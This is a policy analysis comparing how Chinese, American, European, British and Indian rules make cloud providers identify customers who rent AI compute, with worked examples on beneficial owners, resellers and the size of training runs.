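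The proposal left the reporting threshold to later notices. Executive Order 14110 had set an interim threshold, which covered training that used more than 10²⁶ operations in total on a cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Cloud providers would have had to report customers above the threshold, but the reporting rule would not have stopped the training. Commerce could separately restrict accounts held by particular foreigners, or by people in particular countries, but only after finding a link to malicious hacking.

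### Would it have been worth the cost?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, asked the government to revise or rescind Executive Order 13984 itself. The Chamber called know-your-customer requirements costly, burdensome for small firms and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. It preferred incentives for good security practice. The i2Coalition said providers would face large fines and possible criminal charges, with no "safe harbor", a set of steps that would guarantee compliance.

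The US Department of Commerce estimated that its customer-identification rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The high figure is more than 600 times the low one, mainly because the department was unsure how many companies the rule would affect. The low estimate is based on about 25 providers and no American resellers. The high estimate adds all 1,812 American telecom resellers, though the department acknowledges that most of them probably do not resell cloud services. It expected an employee to take 20 minutes on average to identify and verify a customer and keep the records.

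Twenty minutes is a long time in a business where customers get servers automatically. Huawei verifies holders of mainland ID cards immediately because a computer can query existing records. American providers could also automate much of the work, but they would have to build the checks or buy them from private companies.

The Department had already answered some of these objections because they had come up in a 2021 consultation. It offered flexible programs and the abuse-deterrence exemption to reduce costs, and asked for suggestions on safe harbours. It refused to exempt small companies as a group, arguing that hackers could exploit any unregulated provider. Several of the 21 comments in the 2021 consultation supported broad record-keeping, and commenters generally favoured verifying all prospective customers.

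The Department of Commerce gave a weaker reply to commenters who warned that skilled hackers would get around identity checks. It acknowledged that it lacked the data to measure the benefits precisely, and pointed instead to the great harm that cyberattacks can do. That harm justifies some expense, but it does not show that identity checks would prevent many attacks. China's experience with borrowed accounts suggests that determined customers would find someone to register for them.

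### An unfinished proposal

The consultation on the US Commerce Department's proposed customer-identification rule for cloud providers closed on 29 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, a policy tracker entry, lists nothing after that date and gives the status as "processing consultation". AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, another tracker entry based on a copy of the text from March 2025, lists the rule as neither enacted nor finalised. American cloud companies therefore have no duty to follow it. Neither entry records a withdrawal of the proposal.

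President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the proposed training reports and checks by foreign resellers. He did not revoke his own Executive Order 13984, so Commerce could still finish the proposed identification rules for direct foreign customers. Its apparent inaction for more than two years suggests that it has had other priorities.

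### The 2026 rule works through the chips

Export controls became the main American instrument instead, but they had long left a gap for rented chips. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's note, BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules.

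The new rule, numbered RIN 0694-AK50, took effect on 19 November 2026 as section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. It applies to the chips, not directly to the rental contract. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers covered chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo covers China, including Hong Kong, and Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, also names Cuba, Iran and North Korea among the more than 20 embargoed countries.

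The control applies wherever the data centre is. Morrison Foerster explains that it also covers later changes of use, such as when an operator that bought chips for European customers starts renting them to a Chinese customer. The chips remain under American control even when they are built into a foreign-made server.

BIS had already applied a similar test to buyers. Under a policy published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, by default it refuses AI chips to any company outside China whose parent is in China. The November rule extends this concern to companies that use such chips remotely.

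Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This threat gives the United States leverage over foreign operators that it could not easily inspect or fine, as long as they want more American chips.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes a US rule that exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. US-headquartered companies are exempt from the licence requirement if they file monthly reports.

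### How much compute is "significant"?

The threshold is 12 million units of aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800. If the rule adds up the chips' scores, the threshold is about 760 H100s, or fewer of a faster chip.

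A trading company that rented a thousand H100s would exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP, while a student with a small server would fall far below it. The threshold is still low compared with the one in Executive Order 14110. At 8 bits per operation, 12 million TPP is 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and hardware at that level would need more than two years, running perfectly, to complete the 10²⁶ operations that counted as a large training run in 2023.

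The order's main threshold measured the total computation in one training run, whereas the 2026 rule's threshold measures available computing capacity. A customer can therefore pass the new threshold before it has trained anything, or while it only runs finished models.

It is less certain whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all companies from the listed countries combined. Morrison Foerster describes compute provided to or for "companies" from those countries, which suggests a combined total. Wiley Rein writes of compute provided to "an entity", which suggests a separate total for each. If ten Chinese customers each rent 100 H100s from an operator, they exceed the threshold together but not individually. Under the combined reading, the operator has to trace the parents of its small customers too.

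The rule also combines "linked" data centres, meaning facilities that share resources and balance work over a network as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one service between two buildings. A customer could probably still rent 500 H100s from each of three unrelated operators, since each would see only its own share. Ansari's point about coordination between providers largely applies here too.

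### What the operator must find out

The operator needs to know where a customer is headquartered, who its ultimate parent is and where that parent is based. It also needs to track how much compute such customers use. Johnson quotes a sentence in the rule that also requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries.

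That sentence does not mention any documents, databases or percentage of shares. It leaves the operator with a harder question to answer than the 2024 proposal, and with fewer instructions. By contrast, a Chinese cloud company working under Chinese law has clear instructions about whom to register, and can find the answer it needs from a business licence and an ID card.

The rule applies when the supplier has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. Export law defines "knowledge" as the 2024 proposal did, so a supplier who deliberately avoids finding out can still be liable. If a supplier makes a serious enquiry and the customer lies convincingly, the customer still gets to use the chips, but the supplier is less likely to be liable.

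### Early reactions

The rule is only a few weeks old, so the reactions concern its drafting rather than its effects. Morrison Foerster says the industry should comment on the threshold and the method of adding up compute. The firm also calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese companies remotely "contestable". Wiley Rein concludes that BIS has greatly narrowed, but not eliminated, its old exemption for cloud computing.

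BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule written by anyone else. This might affect how readily BIS can explain ambiguous passages to the companies that have to obey them, though it does not affect the rule's legal force.

As an "interim final rule", it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and the government may revise the text afterwards.

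### Egan and Heim's scheme, and what has become of it

Egan and Heim published their proposal in October 2023, the same month as Biden's executive order. Parts of their scheme appear in both American texts. The 2024 proposal covers beneficial owners and reports on large training runs, and the 2026 rule includes a compute threshold.

An American company could train the world's most capable model on rented chips without appearing in a report under the 2024 proposal, and the 2026 rule would apply to it only if it had a parent in a listed country. That limit is sensible for a rule against foreign hackers or Chinese competitors, but it leaves a large gap if the worry is that a model might help somebody build a biological weapon, because that danger does not depend on the developer's nationality.

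Both Heim and colleagues and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* later set out broader schemes, but these remain research proposals. In the United States, political support has gone to the narrower aim of keeping compute from China.

### Europe, Britain and India

The European Union does not directly require cloud companies to identify their customers. Its NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law from 2022, requires them to manage security risks and report serious incidents. Article 28 of the directive does require customers' details to be collected and verified, but only for domain name registration. Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, prosecutors and courts can order hosting companies to hand over subscriber information, but companies can provide only the information they already have.

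The EU's AI Act requires AI developers, rather than cloud providers, to report large training projects. A company must notify the European Commission if its general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The Commission thus learns of large projects by developers that sell in Europe, including American ones. But a developer that wants to stay hidden will not report itself, whereas a cloud provider would at least notice the size of the order.

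Britain's 2018 Network and Information Systems Regulations likewise cover the security of cloud services, not the identity of their customers. In both places, companies must avoid dealing with people and firms under financial sanctions. Providers therefore have a reason to check customers' names against sanctions lists, but they can do so without verifying the names.

India has the most demanding list of customer details that providers must record. On 28 April 2022 its national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued binding directions to data centres and to providers of cloud services, virtual private servers and virtual private networks. Providers must record customers' "validated" names, addresses and contact numbers, the dates of hire, and the IP addresses assigned to them. They must also record each customer's purpose in hiring the service and its "ownership pattern", and keep all these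 records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

The Indian directions cover all four questions about a customer, whatever the size of the rental. However, the word "validated" applies to names and contact details, not to purpose or ownership. A customer could give "software testing" as the purpose and a holding company as the owner, and the provider's record would be complete. Several foreign VPN companies removed their servers from India rather than keep such records.

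### The rules side by side

Few researchers seem to have compared China's registration rules with these Western texts. Lee and Liu compared China with South Korea before any of the American rules existed. Research on compute has used banking law as its model rather than China's rules. The table below compares only the identity checks and the duties attached to them, leaving out ownership and intended use.

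| | China: real-name registration | 2024 US proposal | 2026 US remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Binding | Apparently never finalised | Binding since 19 November 2026; open to comment |
| Domestic and foreign customers | Everyone served in mainland China | Foreign customers and owners; Americans only to establish that they are American | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another listed country |
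| Small and large customers | All, with no minimum | All, including free trials; training reports only for large models | Above 12 million TPP |
| Identity data | True identity; in practice name, ID or company number, and phone number | Name, address, payment, email, phone and internet addresses; no national ID number | Headquarters and ultimate parent |
| Independent verification | Implied or required by several rules; in practice a match with state, bank or phone records | Required; the provider chooses the method | "Robust due diligence" |
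| Repeat checks | On suspicion of fraud | Periodic, at intervals the provider chooses | The control follows later changes of use |
| Records | Network logs for six months; the real-name articles set no period for identity records | Two years after the account closes or was last used | Five years, under general export rules |
| Maximum sanctions | RMB 5 million under the Fraud Law and loss of licence; prison in some cases after ignoring an official order | $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the transaction; up to 20 years in prison if wilful | $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the transaction; up to 20 years in prison if wilful |

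China's identity check is strongest for its own citizens, while the American proposal would have focused only on foreigners, whose identities are hardest to verify. A simple ranking of the two would therefore be misleading. A Chinese provider can probably verify the identity of a customer from Wuhan better than an American provider could, but it has no obvious advantage with a customer from Jakarta.

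The Beijing police benchmark caps the fine at RMB 500,000 (about $74,000), however many unidentified customers a provider has. Under the American proposal, a provider with 50 unverified customers could be fined $12.5 million, before any adjustment for inflation, if Commerce treated each customer as a separate violation. The Chinese penalties already apply to cloud companies, and regulators have imposed some of them, but nobody has paid a fine under the American proposal.

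## Owners, resellers and other people behind a verified account

The Fraud Law requires banks and payment companies to carry out due diligence on customers and identify their beneficial owners, both when an account opens and for as long as the relationship lasts (Article 15). It requires a cloud company's customers to provide only their true identity (Article 21). If a shell company opens a bank account and uses it to rent servers, the bank must find out who is behind the company, but the cloud provider does not have to.

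### Does any other rule cover owners?

Article 17 of the Fraud Law requires the telecom regulator and the finance, company-registration and tax authorities to build a shared system for looking up information on companies' accounts. It also requires company registries to inspect firms suspected of false registration and to make it easier for banks and payment companies to identify owners, but it provides no such help for cloud companies.

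Most ownership checks in China come from the Anti-Money Laundering Law, *中华人民共和国反洗钱法*, which the legislature revised in 2024. The law covers banks, securities firms, insurers, trust companies and payment companies. It also covers property developers and estate agents, dealers in precious metals and stones, and lawyers, accountants and notaries who handle certain transactions, but it does not name cloud companies.

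The due-diligence rules of the central bank and two other financial regulators, *金融机构客户尽职调查和客户身份资料及交易记录保存管理办法* (2025), cover financial leasing companies. A financial leasing company that leased AI servers to a customer would therefore have to identify the customer's owners, while a cloud company that rented out the same servers by the hour would not.

Article 40 of the Anti-Money Laundering Law comes closest to requiring cloud providers to check who owns their customers. It requires every organisation and individual to stop providing "financial and other services" to people on official terrorism and sanctions lists, and to organisations that those people directly or indirectly control. If "other services" includes renting out servers, a cloud provider could breach this by serving a company that a listed person secretly owned. But the law requires financial institutions, not cloud companies,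 to obtain the lists and check their customers against them. The article also doesn't cover a customer whose hidden owner isn't on a list.

The central bank and other departments can extend the Anti-Money Laundering Law to more kinds of business, so no new statute would be needed to make cloud companies identify who owns their customers. But the test is the risk of money laundering, and a company that pays for its chips with legally obtained money may pose very little.

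### The register of beneficial owners

China has had a national register of beneficial owners since 1 November 2024. The central bank and the market regulator set it up under *受益所有人信息管理办法* (2024). China already published companies' main shareholders, but *关于《市场主体受益所有人信息管理暂行办法（草案公开征求意见稿）》的说明*, the explanatory note to an earlier version of the rules, says that legal shareholdings are not enough to show who benefits from a company or controls it.

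Companies, partnerships and Chinese branches of foreign companies have to file. A person counts as a beneficial owner if he or she:

- ultimately owns at least 25 per cent of the business, directly or through other companies;
- does not meet that test, but ultimately has at least 25 per cent of the votes or of the right to profits;
- does not meet the ownership test, but actually controls the business, alone or with others.

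A person can be a beneficial owner of a cloud customer without being one of its direct shareholders. Suppose Li owns 20 per cent of a holding company directly, and also owns half of an investment firm that has another 50 per cent of the holding company. If the holding company owns 70 per cent of the customer, Li's share of the customer is 0.7 × (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.315, or 31.5 per cent, which makes him a beneficial owner.

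People who control a company can be its beneficial owners even if they own little or none of it. The two agencies' filing guide, *受益所有人信息备案指南* (2024), counts a founder who holds 3 per cent of a company but decides its strategy and senior appointments through personal influence. It also counts a man who controls a company through his mother, who owns 70 per cent of it. On paper, this definition is at least as wide as the American one that Egan and Heim adopt, and it would also cover many people whom a search for the customer's ultimate parent company would miss.

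Some filings name people who are not owners. If nobody meets the three tests, the company names the person in charge of its daily management. State-controlled companies name their legal representative, because no individual owns the state's shares. A foreign company's branch names the parent's beneficial owners and at least one senior manager of the branch. A foreign company that rents Chinese servers without opening a branch does not have to file.

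New companies file details of their beneficial owners when they register, and must report changes within 30 days. Older companies had until 1 November 2025 to file. Sole traders are exempt, and a small company can be exempted if its registered capital is no more than RMB 10 million (about $1.5 million) and all its shareholders are individuals. It must also declare, by ticking a box online, that nobody except its shareholders controls it or profits from it, and that they do so only through their shares.

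That is a sensible way to spare a family restaurant some paperwork, but it also suits someone setting up a shell company. Registered capital does not limit how much a company can spend on chips, and an investigator would want to check whether the declaration is true. The fine for false information is small. The central bank first orders a correction, and if the company refuses, the bank can fine it up to RMB 50,000 (about $7,400).

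### A cloud provider cannot look

The register is not public, and cloud companies are not among those given access to it. *《受益所有人信息管理办法》答记者问*, an official question-and-answer document about the rules, contrasts China's approach with Britain's public register and says China puts more weight on confidentiality, as the United States and Singapore do. State bodies can get the information when they need it for their work. Financial institutions and other businesses with anti-money-laundering duties can consult it to carry out those duties.

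A provider can look up a company's published shareholders and ask the customer who owns it. It may have good reason to do so, because the United States can require a Chinese data centre to screen its customers as a condition of a chip sale. The data centre would have to do that screening without access to China's ownership register.

Some providers have affiliates that can check who owns a corporate customer. Alibaba Cloud accepts a company's Alipay account as proof of identity, and Alipay, as a payment company, must identify its corporate customers' beneficial owners. But the Anti-Money Laundering Law requires payment companies to keep customer information confidential, and allows financial groups to share it internally only for anti-money-laundering purposes. So Alipay may know who owns a company while Alibaba Cloud, which relied on Alipay to verify the company, does not.

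### A shareholder who holds shares for someone else

For example, the trading company that wants to rent a thousand AI chips might have two registered shareholders, Chen with 70 per cent and Wu with 30 per cent. Chen is also the legal representative. Under a private agreement, Chen is a nominee shareholder who holds his shares for Zhao. Zhao put up the money, decides how Chen votes and takes the profits.

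The company passes every check a cloud provider makes. Its business licence is valid, Chen's face matches his ID card, and the random payment arrives in the company's bank account.

The filing guide has an example with exactly these shareholdings, in which all three people are beneficial owners. Chen and Wu qualify through their registered shares, and Zhao through his right to the votes and profits and his control of the company. An honest filing would therefore reveal Zhao. The company does not qualify for the small-company exemption, since somebody other than a shareholder controls it, but it could tick the box anyway. Both of its shareholders are individuals, so if its capital is low enough, nothing in its public record would contradict the declaration.

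The bank has a better chance of finding Zhao. *金融机构客户受益所有人识别管理办法* (2025), a set of central bank rules in force since 20 January 2026, bars banks from relying on the register alone. A bank must understand who owns and controls the customer and compare its findings with the register. If it finds a serious mismatch and believes the register is wrong, it must report this within 30 working days. If it finds a nominee arrangement, it must take extra steps suited to the case. It can demand the nominee agreement, visit the company, or watch for payments to and from people who are not shareholders, employees or business partners. A bank that fails to carry out the ownership check at all can be fined RMB 200,000 to 2 million.

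The weakness is that the bank takes those extra steps only once something looks wrong. Besides a nominee arrangement, the warning signs include circular shareholdings, foreign owners whose registration the bank cannot verify, and frequent unexplained changes of legal representative. A tidy company with two local shareholders has none of these. If the bank considers the customer low-risk, it may accept what the customer says about ownership and control. Banks also have until January 2028 to bring the last of their existing customers up to the new standard, although the deadline for the riskier ones passed in July 2026.

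| Record | Does it reveal Zhao? | Who can see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published company register | No; it names Chen and Wu | Anyone |
| Beneficial-ownership register | Yes, if the company files honestly | State bodies; banks and others with anti-money-laundering duties |
| Bank's customer file | Only if the bank has looked beyond Chen | The bank; authorities with legal powers to obtain it |
| Bank's payment records | Perhaps, if Zhao's money came from an account in his name | The bank; authorities with legal powers to obtain them |
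| Nominee agreement | Yes, if Chen and Zhao wrote one | Chen and Zhao; a bank or investigator who obtains it |
| Cloud provider's account record | No; it names the company and whoever completed the check | The provider; police on request |

The provider can see only the published register and its own account record, and Zhao appears in neither. It might learn about him by asking, since a customer with nothing to hide may answer truthfully, but Chinese law does not require the provider to ask.

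### Employees and shared accounts

The person using an account may be unknown even when its owner is known. A provider must ask for the identity of the "user", which in practice means whoever makes the contract, so for a company account the user is the company.

Employees with separate Huawei logins are covered by their employer's verification, and Huawei bills the employer for everything they use, according to Huawei's account guide. A university laboratory could give thirty students their own logins in this way. Huawei would have verified the university, so the laboratory would have to know who the students were.

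China Telecom's cloud contract, *中国电信天翼云服务协议* (2021), requires customers to supply the names and contact details of the people who manage the account and its passwords, and to update the list when it changes. The contract does not describe any check of those names. It also treats every instruction from the account as coming from the customer or somebody the customer authorised. This makes the customer responsible if an employee misuses the account, which matters in a dispute over a bill, but it doesn't identify the employee.

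Regulators have proposed checking users more often. The police ministry's Draft Cybercrime Law, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）*, would require telecom, financial and internet companies to re-verify the people who actually use phone cards, bank accounts and "network accounts", and to do so more often in places and periods with a lot of online crime. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration proposed a similar rule for internet information services. *Cyberspace Administration of China, Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services* (Mok, 2026) summarises it as "dynamic verification" of users' account information. Neither text is law yet, and it is unclear whether either would cover every cloud account.

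Repeated checks would make it riskier to lend an account to a stranger, because the lender would have to take part in each one. They would not work against Chen, who could pass every face scan. The Draft Cybercrime Law would not require cloud companies to ask who owns their customers.

### Resellers and compute-rental platforms

Many customers rent servers through an intermediary, and how much the cloud company learns about them depends on the arrangement. Huawei has two kinds of partnership. In one, the partner finds the customer, who then deals with Huawei directly. In the other, the customer buys from the partner, gets invoices from the partner, and can spend only the funds the partner allots. In both cases the customer has its own Huawei account, which is linked to the partner's and subject to the usual real-name check, so Huawei should have the end customer's name even when the partner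 handles all the money.

A compute-rental platform, by contrast, can run its customers' jobs on its own account. It may own some chips and rent others from cloud companies or firms with spare machines, then rent out the combined capacity. If the trading company became such a platform and divided its thousand chips among ten AI developers, the cloud provider would still see one verified customer.

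The trading company would then be a provider itself. It would need a licence, because MIIT's data-centre guidance counts model training for customers as data-centre business. Under the Fraud Law, it would also have to require true identities from its own customers, the ten developers, as any reseller would.

No rule like the one for Internet of Things cards requires a reseller to pass its customers' names to the company that supplied the chips. Licensed access providers submit their data to the telecom regulator instead.

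The supplier can use its contract to fill some of the gap. China Telecom's customers promise to use the service under their own verified identity. They need China Telecom's written consent to let any third party use it, except for subsidiaries whose use both sides have agreed to. They also may not hand over the network addresses it assigns them. If they break the rule on third parties, China Telecom can end the contract. It could presumably require a list of the reseller's customers before giving consent, but the standard terms do not commit it to doing so. The terms also do not set out how it would detect a reseller that never asked for consent.

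If the trading company is licensed and does its job, somebody has a true name for each of the ten developers, though a supplier that wanted to add up one developer's use across several platforms would have to collect the names from each platform. If the company is unlicensed, perhaps nobody has the names. The ban on unlicensed business is strict enough, but it can be enforced only when somebody notices a violation.

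Article 19 of the Draft Cybercrime Law would forbid anyone to provide cloud computing, or to pool and rent out compute, for people they *know* are using networks to break the law. Penalties would include a fine of up to ten times the illegal income, up to 15 days' detention in serious cases, and loss of the business licence. Naming the compute rental industry explicitly is an advance, but the ban applies only to providers who know of the lawbreaking, and a platform that asks customers few questions may not know. The draft does not define "know", whereas the American export rules treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. NPC Observer's page tracking the bill, *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China*, lists it as not yet enacted.

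### What the police can piece together

A cloud provider's knowledge of its customers is a poor measure of the Chinese system, because the state can combine the provider's record with others. Police investigating a suspicious server can get the customer's name from the cloud company, its filing from the ownership register, and its payments from the bank. In fraud cases, Article 20 of the Fraud Law provides for police and regulators to run a system for instant enquiries into the funds involved. Zhao could hide from the cloud company fairly easily but might struggle to hide from an investigator who traced the payments.

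The Draft Cybercrime Law would make this easier. It would require the police to promote the sharing of cybercrime information between government departments, and require network operators to provide technical interfaces and help with decryption. Human Rights Watch (2026), which opposes the bill as a threat to human rights, says it would bring telecom, internet and banking rules into a single framework. Like the drafters, it expects the bill to strengthen the authorities' ability to trace people across platforms.

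The objection is right about what the state could learn, but some limits remain, at least on paper. Under the Anti-Money Laundering Law, courts and other judicial bodies may use customer data obtained under it only in criminal cases related to money laundering. An investigator worried about a dangerous AI model would need another legal route to the bank's records. The register is also only as reliable as the company's filing. Banks must keep customer and transaction records for at least ten years, compared with six months for network logs, so investigators might still be able to prove that Zhao paid for the chips long after the provider had deleted its logs.

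The bigger difference from a customer check is timing. The police combine these records after something, such as a fraud victim's complaint, gives them a reason to look. The American remote-access rule requires the operator to identify the customer's ultimate parent before it provides chips above the threshold, when it can still refuse. A company that quietly trains a model harms nobody while it is doing so, which leaves no victim to go to the police. Zhao could rent the chips, finish the training run and copy the model elsewhere before anyone had cause to ask who he was.

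## What providers learn about the customer's intended use

A Chinese cloud provider is most likely to ask about a customer's plans when the customer wants to put a website online. MIIT requires a filing for mainland websites that covers what the site is for. A company that rents servers to train a model has no public site to register, so it can usually rent them without telling anyone what it is building.

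### Website filing

The provider reviews an ICP filing application before the authorities make the final decision, according to Alibaba Cloud's *ICP Filing*. The applicant gives details of the server, the website and the person or organisation behind it. After approval, the site's owner has 30 days to file with the police as well.

Huawei's customer guide *ICP 备案 备案前准备* (2025) shows how officials learn what customers will use their websites for. It lists service types for websites. An individual in Beijing may choose only "other" and has to add a note about the site's content. Customers with sites in fields such as news, publishing, education and medicine need approval from the authority for that field before filing, and a Beijing locksmith needs documents from the police. A company that wants to file more than about four domain names usually has to submit a written plan for its sites.

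Filing can also reveal a user that the account check missed. Suppose one company rents a server from Huawei and lets a second company run a website on it. The first company can generate an authorisation code, which the second uses to file the site from its own account and under its own name. The domain name must belong to the second company, one of its shareholders or a senior manager. MIIT's system checks the domain registration before the provincial regulator reviews the application.

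The filing describes the website but not anything else that runs on the server. An online shop might use 1 per cent of a machine's capacity, and its filing would not show how the other 99 per cent was used.

### A training job without a website

Alibaba Cloud's *What is an ICP filing* explains that customers need a filing if they run a website or app through a domain name that points to a mainland server. A training job itself appears to need no such filing, because the engineers log in privately, upload their data, start the program and download the finished model, and the public does not visit the server.

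Alibaba requires a filing before a domain name points to a server. A developer who pointed one at the training servers, even for a staff dashboard, would probably need to submit a filing, which would describe the dashboard.

At Huawei, a server can support a filing only if it is on a prepaid plan of at least three months, including renewals, so short rentals and servers billed by the hour do not qualify. If the finished model runs a public chatbot, the chatbot's website will need a filing, but the customer may submit it months after training and through a different provider.

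### Monitoring for fraud

A provider's main duty to watch for misuse while a customer is using the service comes from Article 25 of the Fraud Law. It requires telecom and internet companies to take reasonable care and to monitor, identify and deal with activity that appears to use their services to support fraud. The services covered include internet access, server hosting, network storage and other services related to network resources. Unlike Article 21, Article 25 does not name cloud services, but a company that rents out servers and storage would struggle to argue that it was exempt.

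The law does not define reasonable care and refers to other state regulations for the details. It defines the fraud in question as using telecom or network technology to cheat people out of property from a distance. A provider might detect such fraud by noticing a copy of a bank's website, complaints from victims or an account that shares a phone number with a known scam.

Training a model produces none of these signs. A gang training a voice-cloning model for scam calls would look much like a publisher building software to narrate audiobooks. The provider might catch the gang later if the gang also used its services to make the calls.

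Article 6 also requires providers to assess the fraud risks of new lines of business. A cloud company that begins renting out AI chips should therefore consider how fraudsters might use them. This assessment covers the product, so the company can complete it without asking customers about their plans.

Police statistics give some idea of what the authorities look for. By mid-September 2026, the police had handled more than 36,000 cybercrime cases in that year's campaign, according to *公安部：今年已侦办网络违法犯罪案件3.6万余起* (何, 2026). More than 11,000 were about online rumours, 4,100 about personal data, 3,900 about hacking and 2,500 about online abuse. The police listed no category for AI training. The listed categories cover about 22,000 cases, and the police describe the rest too briefly for anyone to infer a hidden interest in training.

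### What contracts forbid

A provider can ban more than the law does, because customers have to accept its terms. Chinese cloud contracts commonly forbid illegal content, spam, fraud and attacks on other computers. Some also restrict who may use the service. China Telecom, for example, requires written consent before a customer lets a third party use it.

These clauses let a provider suspend a suspicious customer without waiting for the police. But they only list forbidden uses, so a customer can accept them without saying what it will do. Training a language model is a lawful and profitable use that cloud companies advertise their services for. India's rules at least make the provider record a purpose, even if nobody checks it.

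### Registration when a model reaches the public

The state regulates a model more closely when its developer offers it to the public. Under the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies issued in 2023, developers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. During an inspection, they must also explain where their training data came from, how much there was and how they labelled it.

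The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a model for its own staff or for customers abroad without registering it under these rules. The measures set no threshold of training compute, and they require whoever offers the AI service to register, so a cloud company that only rents out the chips has nothing to register.

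One set of rules, the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, does apply during development. In force since December 2023, the Measures require outside experts to conduct a second review of certain sensitive research, including the development of models that can mobilise public opinion. The organisation must enter the project in a national register within 30 days of approval.

The state may therefore learn about some models before their release. But the developer decides whether its project falls into the sensitive category, which is based on influence over public opinion. A model for designing proteins could use far more compute than a chatbot and still fall outside that category. These rules also do not require the cloud provider to report anything.

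### Two customers with the same file

Two companies open accounts with the same provider. Each enters its business licence number and its legal representative's details, and confirms a small payment to its bank account. For the next 30 days, one rents a small server and the other rents 1,000 AI chips.

Assume that each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's theoretical speed in the number format most often used for training. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is

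1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is roughly three times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The table is based on assumed prices of RMB 100 a month for the small server and RMB 15 an hour for each chip.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Identity file | Licence number, legal representative, bank check | Licence number, legal representative, bank check |
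| Rental | One small server for 30 days | 1,000 AI chips for 30 days |
| Useful operations per second | 10¹¹ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Total operations | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.04 × 10²⁴ |
| Bill | RMB 100 | RMB 10.8 million |

The two companies' identity files are the same, although the second company has used four million times as much computing. The provider almost certainly knows about the difference, because it has billed the second company for 720,000 chip-hours. It has probably also assigned that company a salesperson, who may well know what the chips are for.

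The bill alone does not prove that the customer trained a model, because a thousand chips could also spend the month running a chatbot. The pattern of use helps to distinguish the two. Training usually keeps all the chips busy at the same time, with heavy traffic between them and little to the outside, whereas a chatbot's workload rises and falls with the number of people using it.

No national rule appears to require the provider to report the second customer. The Fraud Law's reporting duty applies only when there are signs of fraud, and MIIT's data-centre guidance covers abnormal use, which does not include a paid order. The absence of a rule is hard to confirm because Chinese regulators also give companies unpublished instructions. A provider could presumably choose to tell the authorities about a large customer.

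American and European rules would not require a report on a training run of 10²⁴ operations either. The United States proposed requiring reports on foreign training runs but never brought the rule into force, and its interim threshold was 10²⁶ operations. Developers must notify the European Commission at 10²⁵ operations, which the second company would need about 290 days of continuous computing to reach.

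### What the Draft Cybercrime Law would add

The Ministry of Public Security's Draft Cybercrime Law comes closest to a general requirement to disclose intended use. Article 13 would require anyone who obtains network access, domain registration, server hosting, space rental or certain other services to register their true identity, installation address and "scope of use" (使用范围).

The wording of Article 13 suggests that "scope of use" may mean the places or functions for which a customer is allowed to use a line, rather than the customer's purpose. The article refers to an installation address, which makes sense for a phone line or a broadband connection but makes very little sense for a server rented by the hour. The two specific violations it lists are subletting lines and moving them to another address without updating the registration. If "scope of use" does mean purpose, this would be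 a real change, since today's real-name articles require customers only to identify themselves.

It is also unclear whether the article covers cloud services. It does not name them, although Articles 19 and 39 of the same draft do. However, its list of services ends with the Chinese equivalent of "etc.", and renting a server could count as hosting or space rental, so a regulator could easily interpret the article to include cloud services. If required to state an intended use, a customer could still write "software development", because the article does not require the provider to check the answer.

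The penalties add to that doubt. Customers who break Article 13 could face a fine and detention. The clause penalizing providers for identity failures cites Articles 16 and 17 but not Article 13, so a provider that never asked about scope of use would not clearly be liable under that clause.

Article 16 of the draft would require a company to recheck a user's identity promptly after noticing "abnormal operations", which the draft does not define, and to restrict or stop the service if the user failed the check. Users could object, and the company would have to restore the service if its review cleared them. A sudden jump from one server to a thousand chips might count as abnormal, but the provider would only be confirming the user's identity again and would not learn the reason for the jump.

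Article 19 bans providing cloud services or compute to people known to be breaking the law online. The ban doesn't cover everyone with a criminal record, so someone once convicted of fraud could still rent chips to train a translation model. Article 57 provides for a blacklist that can stop people from opening new accounts, but it is for people punished for breaking the real-name rules.

The draft has more to say about monitoring. Under Article 39, companies that offer hosting, space rental or cloud services would have to find and block:

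- illegal information, websites and apps;
- attacks that flood a target with traffic;
- malicious code and networks of hijacked computers;
- illegally established virtual private networks.

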